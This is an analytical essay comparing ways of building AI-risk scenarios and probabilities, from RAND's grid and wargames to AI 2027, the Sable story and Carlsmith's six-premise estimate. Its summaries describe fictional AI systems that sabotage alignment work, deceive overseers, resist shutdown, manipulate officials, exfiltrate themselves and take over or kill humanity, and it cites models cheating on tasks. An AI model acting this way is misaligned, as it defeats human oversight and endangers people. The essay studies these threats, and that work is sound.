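The simplest method is to take two important unknowns, give each a few possible values and write a story for every combination. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, did this at RAND to help US policymakers prepare. They asked whether one actor would lead AGI development or several would race closely, and who would gain power as a result. With two answers to one question and four to the other, they had eight scenarios:

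| Who gains power? | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither the United States nor its adversaries | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the scenario The AGI Coup, AI systems take over. A few companies rush to build AGI, and businesses and armed forces come to depend on it. The AI systems coordinate with one another and pursue their own goals, and by the time people notice, the systems have become too essential to switch off. Humanity survives, but AI systems determine much of global policy for their own benefit. None of the eight scenarios ends in human extinction.

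Human takeover is harder to find in this grid because the question about who gains refers to countries. In The New '90s, the US government takes direct control of AI development, and the United States ends up deciding who may use the most advanced AI. In Authoritarian Advantage, China exports surveillance technology, and AI helps authoritarian leaders repress dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. Either scenario could lead to permanent rule by a few people, but The New '90s would stay in the same cell even if an American president used the AI to cancel elections.

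Pavel and colleagues started with a different list of futures, which they discussed in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They sorted these futures by whether people managed to govern AGI, and classed one country or alliance seizing control of AGI as a failure of governance. Their final grid treats the same kind of dominance as a gain for the United States or for its adversaries, depending on who achieves it. That suits advice to US policymakers, but the grid is a poor tool for judging whether one country's dominance would be a catastrophe for everyone else.

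The grid also gives every cell equal space, although some combinations are much less plausible than others. Pavel and colleagues point out that their two questions are not independent. If training AGI becomes cheap, for example, more actors can build it, and the United States will find it harder to dominate. Pavel and colleagues also chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their probability, so AI takeover does not have a one in eight chance just because it fills one of the eight cells.

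The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also presents the scenarios in *The future of AI* along two axes. One is whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress is gradual, and the other is whether one dominant actor leads development or several compete. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. They outnumber the four possible combinations because the centre built them from a longer list of uncertainties and used the two axes only to present them.

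Concentrated power appears most clearly in Silicon Blackmail, one of the endings of Big AI, in which a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. In another ending, Loss of Control, AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032. Neither axis is about whether people survive, so extinction can appear only if it is written into an ending.

Two futures in the same position on the axes can also turn out very differently. Plateau has two endings, both decentralised, and which one occurs depends on the result of one company's enormous training run in 2027. In A Bright Winter, the run disappoints, investors lose interest, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. A rival company then releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research group removes the model's safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms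 retailers and local governments.

### Combining many uncertainties

General morphological analysis can handle many more than two uncertainties. It has four steps:

1. List the dimensions, meaning the uncertainties that matter.
2. List the conditions that each dimension could take.
3. Strike out pairs of conditions that could not occur together.
4. Group the remaining combinations into a few scenarios.

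Suppose there are four dimensions with four conditions each. Choosing one condition from every dimension gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. Analysts can check pairs of conditions instead of reading all 256 combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the four dimensions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of conditions, so there are 96 pairs to check. Rejecting one pair removes all 16 combinations that contain it, because the other two dimensions can each take any of their four conditions.

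The Centre for Future Generations used this method to build its five scenarios. The team began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each of those into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether there is a reliable way to align AI that is too capable for people to supervise. A third is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI.

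Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team judged it unrealistic that the United States and China would enter an all-out AI race without automated AI research, and ruling this out removes 128 combinations. After removing others, it grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which it revised with advice from 20 experts.

The team removed some futures that were quite possible. It left out those in which anyone can download powerful models but no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought policymakers would learn more from the cases with misuse. It also chose not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. The number of bad endings in the set therefore reflects what the team considered useful, not how likely a bad ending is.

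The team also dropped factors it thought would mostly follow from others, including job losses and a decisive strategic advantage. This avoids counting the same uncertainty twice. But these factors are central to extreme wealth concentration and human takeover, and without them as dimensions, the writers have to decide whether a given combination leads to either outcome.

### A survey of 15 million combinations

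*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) combines morphological analysis with a survey. Its 14 dimensions include how suddenly AI improves, who develops it first, how countries compete and how well safety techniques work. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper reports a total of 47 conditions, but these numbers add up to 46, as do the conditions in its table of results.

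The researchers asked AI developers, academics, risk analysts and members of online forums on AI alignment to rate each condition. They received 42 responses about impact and 79 about likelihood. Three of the conditions are especially relevant to loss of control and concentrated power:

| Condition | What it means | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-seeking AI | AI systems acquire resources in ways that are hard to detect, and people could easily lose control | 0.84 | 0.65 |
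| Monopolisation | Technology companies buy up smaller firms and talent, and in the extreme case governments can no longer control them | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Centralised diffusion | One laboratory or government programme has the advanced AI to itself | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Respondents thought influence-seeking AI was about as likely as monopolisation but would have a greater impact. They considered it much less likely that a single laboratory or programme would be the only one with advanced AI. "Concentration of power" could therefore score 0.63 if it means a few dominant companies or 0.38 if it means a single project, and both are less extreme than a small group ruling the world.

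The likelihood scores are ratings, not probabilities. The scores for the three conditions on how widely AI spreads (it is available to almost anyone, leading companies in several countries have it, or one project keeps it) add up to 1.53, while the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. The impact scores cover effects on society and security in general, so a high score doesn't mean that respondents expected human extinction.

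Another problem is that Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging their ratings. Human-level AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, fairly rapid transition had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. The pair is therefore rated more likely than human-level AGI alone, which is impossible for a probability because human-level AGI arrives in every case where both happen. Fault trees avoid this error by calculating with the probabilities of the separate events.

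A computer program then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The paper reports 1,120 pairs, although only 981 are possible between conditions from different dimensions, so the program presumably used some of them more than once. Kilian and colleagues turned the groups into four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | When advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI remains fairly weak, and cyberattacks are the main danger | After about 2062 |
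| Accelerating Change | AI companies become more powerful than states, and change outpaces institutions | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many AI systems form networks that adapt by themselves and may pursue the wrong goals | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | During an arms race, a closed project outside the West suddenly produces AI far beyond human ability | Before 2042 |

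Of the four scenarios, Emergence got the highest impact scores and was the least likely. It could lead to either an AI takeover or a human one, because the AI seeks power and a small group controls the project. Accelerating Change is closer to the corporate dominance in Silicon Blackmail. None of the 14 dimensions includes extinction as a condition, since they mostly cover how AI develops and how people try to govern it rather than what finally happens to humanity.

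Sorting pairs by score also groups conditions that respondents rated similarly, whether or not one would lead to the other. In Accelerating Change, for instance, governance and safety standards are fairly good even though rival blocs are competing for dominance. Kilian and colleagues regard such unusual combinations as an advantage, since other scenario sets seldom include them. But the scores don't show how the conditions could occur together, so that still has to be explained.

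The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its low-capability condition was that AI would remain roughly as capable as it was in 2022, but AI has since improved far beyond that level. Balancing Act, one of the four scenarios, depends on this condition and so no longer describes a possible future.

### Acting out the decisions

In a role-played exercise, the players' choices create the scenario. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent two countries and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others will do that turn. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens,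 partly by comparing the teams' budgets and their military, diplomatic and cyber power. The rules include ways for a team to win and for all the teams to lose.

Several patterns recurred. Companies usually sided with their home countries. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority themselves. Teams found it hard to trust agreements to slow down, and deception was common. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

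This last pattern resembles RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing, in which China takes drastic action because it fears falling permanently behind. Players in a game make the choices that lead to such a war and can explain why each step seemed reasonable at the time, while a grid can only include the war as a possibility. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about war over AI. They also came to think that good outcomes often depend on rival states agreeing to respect each other's autonomy.

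But the games can't show how often these things would happen in reality. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the analysis, and they completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They judged how safe each advanced AI system turned out to be, so whether a system escaped human control depended partly on what they already believed.

The set-up also favours some end states over others. A game that starts with four powerful rivals is more likely to end with several winners than one that starts with a company far in the lead. No team plays ordinary workers or voters, so players may not notice if these people gradually lose influence. At least 39 of the games included AI experts, which made the decisions more realistic, but many players came from groups already interested in the risks.

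RAND's crisis games are narrower. Participants play senior US officials who must advise the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue AI had spread as widely as in the scenario. They therefore wanted the government to prepare in advance with a detailed plan, tougher infrastructure and a quick way to identify an attacker.

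In the other game, the officials learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found across six games that people's advice depended on which catastrophe they feared most. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

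Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Although the game was not about a coup, this is a useful warning about human takeover, because officials might remove checks on their own power for reasons they considered good. The games provide no evidence of how likely either crisis is, since every run begins with one.

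### How the choice of dimensions can hide a catastrophe

A set of scenarios that covers every combination of its chosen dimensions can still leave out whole kinds of catastrophe if a relevant dimension was not included. American emergency planners once used a set of 15 national scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this skewed the resulting list of government capabilities towards terrorism and away from other threats.

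Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices visible. Their library covers concentration of power, loss of control, biological threats and cyber threats, and they ask three yes-or-no questions about each. For concentration of power, they ask whether anyone intends it, whether those involved have the authority to use AI in that way, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers give eight types of case. In one type, power becomes concentrated through legitimate uses of AI without anyone planning it. RAND's grid of countries has no separate place for this type.

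Loss-of-control scenarios are sorted by whether a few actors or many have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. These questions don't distinguish between people dying and people surviving without influence. The researchers rated each scenario's severity separately and classed seven in the whole library as existential. That number depends on their selection method, because when several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they kept the most severe.

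They also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because it is easier to tell when these crises begin and where a government could intervene. This suits emergency planning, but it makes them less likely to select gradual disempowerment, which may have no clear starting point. The difficulty appeared in the team's pilot study, in which the researchers judged which of 13 possible government responses, such as containing AI models or coordinating with other countries, were indispensable in each scenario. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13. One scenario about concentrated power required none, and the team suggests that either their list has a gap or the problem isn't an emergency of the usual kind.

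Analysts could keep catastrophes from dropping out of a set of futures by making the end state a separate dimension. For example, the Centre for Future Generations could add a tenth question to its nine, asking whether the future ends in extinction, control by AI systems, control by a few people, or broad human control. The four answers would increase the number of combinations from 512 to 2,048. The analysts would then have to justify removing any end state.

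Ruling out too many combinations could still remove a catastrophe from the set. Gradual disempowerment, for example, can happen even with aligned AI. It would be lost if the set excluded all 256 combinations in which people have a reliable way to align AI systems but the systems still end up in control, a pairing that might seem impossible.

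## What do detailed stories such as AI 2027 show, and how have they held up?

A single long story can show how one event leads to the next, which a grid of scenarios usually leaves out. The best-known story about AGI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company to a vote in October 2027, then splits into two endings. Misaligned AI kills everyone in one ending, while in the other alignment succeeds and a small committee controls the strongest AI.

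### How the authors built it

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events from start to finish. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they relied on their own models of when AI would automate coding and how much that would speed up research. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

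The authors first wrote an ending without aiming for a particular outcome, and it was extinction. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from the same starting point. In a note to *AI 2027*, they say this was harder because they were trying to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. The extinction ending is therefore the one they found most plausible, and the hopeful branch is their best guess at how people might stay in control.

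The year in *AI 2027*'s title was the single most likely year for AGI according to its forecasters, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander calls the story roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five of the futures they imagined would be slower.

### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, the fictional company, is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its AI research around a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-2.

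A month later, Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research. By September, 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

These later models no longer have to reason in English, so researchers can't simply read their reasoning. Training rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks, but it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-3 learns to produce work that looks good. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it knows that OpenBrain wants something else. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor.

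Researchers then notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is conclusive. A whistleblower leaks the findings, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. With DeepCent only two months behind, the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

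### Extinction or a committee

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials over mostly through excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. It persuades the US military that China is developing terrifying weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the US. Both countries rapidly build robot factories.

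In 2029 the two AI systems propose a peace deal, under which a jointly designed successor will replace them both. The successor serves only the two AI systems, though people believe it will serve both countries. In mid-2030 the successor decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons.

In AI 2027, December 2027 is the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. They then live for about two and a half years, with cures for most diseases and eventually a luxurious basic income, before they are killed. Without the killing, this would be a story about permanent disempowerment. It ends in extinction because AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4, its misaligned AI, cares almost nothing for people, so the arguments about whether a misaligned AI would spare anyone apply directly to that assumption.

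In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but researchers can see when it is plotting. By January 2028 they have used it to develop a training method that works.

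To protect OpenBrain's lead in the meantime, the president effectively shuts down the AI projects of five rival companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. An expanded committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, now controls the strongest AI. Members can read one another's conversations with it, which makes plotting difficult. They allow a mostly fair election in 2028. Around 2030, the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a bloodless coup in China, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

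AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee gives up its power. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, and control could spread from there to the public. Or the ambitious members might purge the rest, after which they would probably rule for as long as they liked. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the two endings as extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power", which is bleaker than AI 2027 itself.

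### Why so much depends on one vote

Power is already concentrated before the committee votes. One company has the best AI, a few people supervise it, and nobody outside can easily overrule them. As in the Apex AI story, the outcome depends on whether the AI obeys those people, which the vote affects. Only two members would have to change their minds to change the ending.

The vote matters less than this suggests, though, because slowing down only gives researchers a chance to solve alignment. In the story they succeed within about three months, but *AI 2027* describes its technical assumptions as optimistic. It also leaves out two other possible outcomes. The committee could slow down, fail to solve alignment and lose control a little later, or it could race ahead and be lucky enough to have an AI that obeyed it.

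In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo founded, published a story in which the head of an AI company quietly takes over the world. The group noted that this "didn't quite happen" in *AI 2027*.

### Sable, a faster route to extinction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a story about an AI called Sable. As Boaz Barak summarises it for Windows on Theory, Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and smuggles out copies of itself. It then creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, and its robots and nanotechnology eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

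Sable has to break out, whereas Agent-4 gains power because its owners trust it. Better security might stop Sable, but it would do little against Agent-4, because OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's security.

Barak, who works at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and more on gradually improving systems, and its companies and security agencies behave plausibly. But he still considers it fairly unlikely, because current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment". They misread instructions, cheat on tasks or ignore common-sense limits, but these failures are related to the task. They generally don't pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that continues, AI monitors won't conspire with the systems they watch, and adding more monitors will catch more failures.

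This is good evidence about today's models, but it doesn't yet count against *AI 2027*. In the story, only Agent-4, in September 2027, deliberately works against its makers. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, and Agent-3 is dishonest but doesn't scheme against them. Barak also expects warning signs before such a disaster. The story has plenty of them, but six of the ten committee members vote to continue despite them.

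Barak does take seriously the possibility that misalignment could grow from one model to the next. When AI helps build its successors, he expects misalignment either to shrink or to grow, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

### What matched

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, while the measurable quantities had changed at about 65% of the predicted pace.

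| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

As AI 2027 predicted, general-purpose assistants that could book a trip or order food struggled to find users in 2025, while specialised coding agents spread quickly. Companies also raised their estimates of how much their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model that matched the story's dates, but only two-thirds as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

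**Automation of research** was behind the story's schedule in early 2026 and may now be ahead of it. The evaluation organisation METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the story. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

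METR's estimate is rough, however, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. That is close to what the story describes for early 2026, so reality would again be behind the story.

**Companies, governments and the public.** AI companies have concentrated on systems that help with AI research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, and they update their models continually. The widespread dislike of AI that Barak describes also fits the story, in which far more Americans disapprove of OpenBrain than approve of it. The story's predictions about governments are harder to grade because governments do little in the part set in 2025 and make their most dramatic decisions in 2027.

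The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind AI 2027 before it was published and expected progress to take longer, partly because of research bottlenecks and government intervention. A year later, FutureSearch found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

### What did not match

The closeness of the race matters more than the missed test score, because both endings of AI 2027 depend on one company being so far ahead that a single committee's decision determines the outcome. If several companies were a month or two apart, a vote to stop at one of them might achieve little, and a committee that controlled one company's AI would still have rivals. AI Futures Project responded with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

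AI was also less useful to programmers in early 2025 than the authors had thought. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. In the story, extreme outbursts by chatbots, like those in 2023 and 2024, stop unless users provoke them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors accept this as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted it.

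A single grade hides these differences, and it depends on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions are about computing power. One of the graders pointed out in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the money category combined revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, with company valuations, which had been behind.

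### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors have changed their minds repeatedly since publication. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), an improved forecasting model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the story.

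Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace described in AI 2027. By then Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, though Lifland gave a one in ten chance that it would take until after 2070.

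By November, after METR's report, everyone who wrote the latest update expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using it. In the story, it arrives in August 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

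Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved by about two years in eight months, which shows how sensitive such dates are to a few new measurements. Other forecasters disagree with one another. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

All of this is evidence about the speed of AI progress. It doesn't show which ending is more likely, because the two endings share every event up to October 2027. It also doesn't confirm that either will happen. December 2026 could look much the same if AI progressed just as fast but developers aligned it without much trouble, or if several companies kept one another in check.

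### Does more detail make a story less likely?

The main objection to such stories is that the detail that makes them less probable also makes them more convincing. For any two events A and B,

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B, given A)

A story in which China steals an American model in 2027 and AI takes over by 2030 is less likely than an AI takeover by 2030 alone, because it leaves out every takeover without a theft. The probability of both events is the probability of the takeover multiplied by the probability of the theft given the takeover, and that last factor can't be greater than 1. The longer story may still sound more believable, because the theft helps to explain the race.

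Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, even though the first group's question covered a break for any reason.

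If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening. With 20 such steps, the chance is about 1%. *AI 2027* contains far more than 20 specific claims, so it is almost certain not to happen exactly as written.

This objection is a strong reason not to treat the story as an exact prediction, but a weak reason to doubt its ending. Misaligned AI could kill everyone without a theft, a 6–4 vote or a company like OpenBrain, and the chance of extinction is the combined probability of every scenario that leads to it. It is a mistake to dismiss extinction because this version is unlikely, or to take it more seriously only because the story is vivid.

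### What the detail is good for

AI 2027 is detailed because, its authors argue, vague claims hide their assumptions. Had they written only that a superintelligence would somehow find a way to win, nobody could have argued with the individual steps. For example, the story assumes that Agent-3, one of its AI systems, reasons in a form people can't read. The authors say that if the first AI systems to automate research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and their story would be significantly different and more optimistic. Someone who doubts the race ending can therefore point to this assumption and watch whether it comes true. The question was still open in mid-2026, when, according to Barak, a summary of an OpenAI model's written reasoning on one mathematical problem ran to 125 pages.

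Detail also lets readers check a story's predictions against events, as in the table of hits and misses. This defence works much better for the early years than for the endings, because people can check predictions about revenue in time to learn from them, but nobody would be left to check the extinction ending if it came true.

Stories can also test policies. Lawfare describes "scenario scrutiny", working out in detail how a proposal would play out. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario published by the *AI 2027* team in July 2026, uses this method. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and be open about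 everything except the trained models. Unlike *AI 2027*, this scenario is a recommendation, so it would not be a failed forecast if no such deal happened.

### Too speculative, and too thin on institutions?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more general criticism in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and frequent descriptions of AI as if it were a person. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or people's ability to act. The reviewers want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies and institutions use AI.

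They searched for papers in September 2024, before *AI 2027* existed, so the review does not cover it. The complaint about institutions fits the Sable story, as Barak summarises it, better than it fits *AI 2027*, where contracts, export controls, shares of computing power and office politics drive much of the plot.

The complaint about treating AI as a person is harder to answer, because the race ending depends on Agent-4's goals and AI 2027 acknowledges that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would develop. The scenario also gives most institutions outside the White House, Beijing and the companies very little to do. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, but neither changes what OpenBrain does next.

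## How do risk models turn a scenario into a probability?

A risk model is meant to cover many chains of events, not just the one that a story such as *AI 2027* follows. The modeller breaks a catastrophe down into the events that could cause it, estimates a probability for each, and combines the estimates. Engineers developed the best-known of these methods for nuclear power and aerospace. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure this way (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

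### Fault trees

A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top, such as damage to a reactor's core. The event's direct causes are below it, then the causes of those causes, down to events whose probabilities someone can estimate. An "and" gate means all the causes below it must happen, and an "or" gate means any one is enough. For example, a hospital loses power if the grid fails *and* its generator fails. The generator fails if it runs out of fuel *or* its motor breaks.

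If the causes are independent, so that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others, the formulas are:

"and": *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

"or": *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The "or" formula calculates the chance that none of the pathways to a catastrophe occurs and subtracts it from 1. Suppose there are three separate pathways, with probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 88.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 11.5%. Adding the three probabilities gives 12%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which more than one pathway occurs.

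Now suppose there is only one pathway, but it has five steps and all of them must happen:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Two people who disagree moderately about each step, one saying 60% and the other 90%, give the outcome probabilities that differ more than sevenfold.

An event tree works in the other direction. It starts from one event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works or fails.

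### Barrett and Baum's tree

In 2016 Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that emerges when an AI system repeatedly improves itself. The tree's two requirements for catastrophe, a decisive strategic advantage and unsafe behaviour, have three conditions each, and all six must hold:

| To gain a decisive strategic advantage | To act unsafely |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce superintelligence | People fail to make its goals safe |
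| Someone builds an AI system that can start the process | It doesn't make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

"Or" gates appear lower down. For instance, someone could build the first self-improving system by inventing a new design or by copying a human brain into software. Copying a brain has an "and" gate, because someone must scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model.

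Barrett and Baum add interventions as separate boxes, with arrows to the events they might prevent. Review boards could stop a risky project or require it to use containment. Restrictions built into the AI, or other AI systems that police it, could make escape less likely. Safety research has arrows to 30 events, because the model includes three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each can fail, and two times when each failure could happen. Since all six main conditions are necessary, halving the chance of any one of them halves the total probability, provided the others stay the same.

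Barrett and Baum didn't put numbers in the tree. Many of the values were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They thought others should attempt it, carefully, because the stakes were so high.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure about the structure of the tree. It includes four types of safety measure that designers could build in before the AI starts to improve itself, such as giving it safe goals or making sure its goals stay the same. They didn't know whether one of these would be enough or all four would be necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of disaster at this gate is then about 6% if one working measure is enough, and about 94% if all four have to work. We couldn't tell which figure is right by making better estimates for the individual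 measures.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did use numbers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. This AI also makes plans and understands what it would gain from having power over people. His argument is a chain of six premises about what happens by 2070, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

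| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
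| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note he added to the report doesn't give new values for the premises.

He never considered the original figure very firm. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

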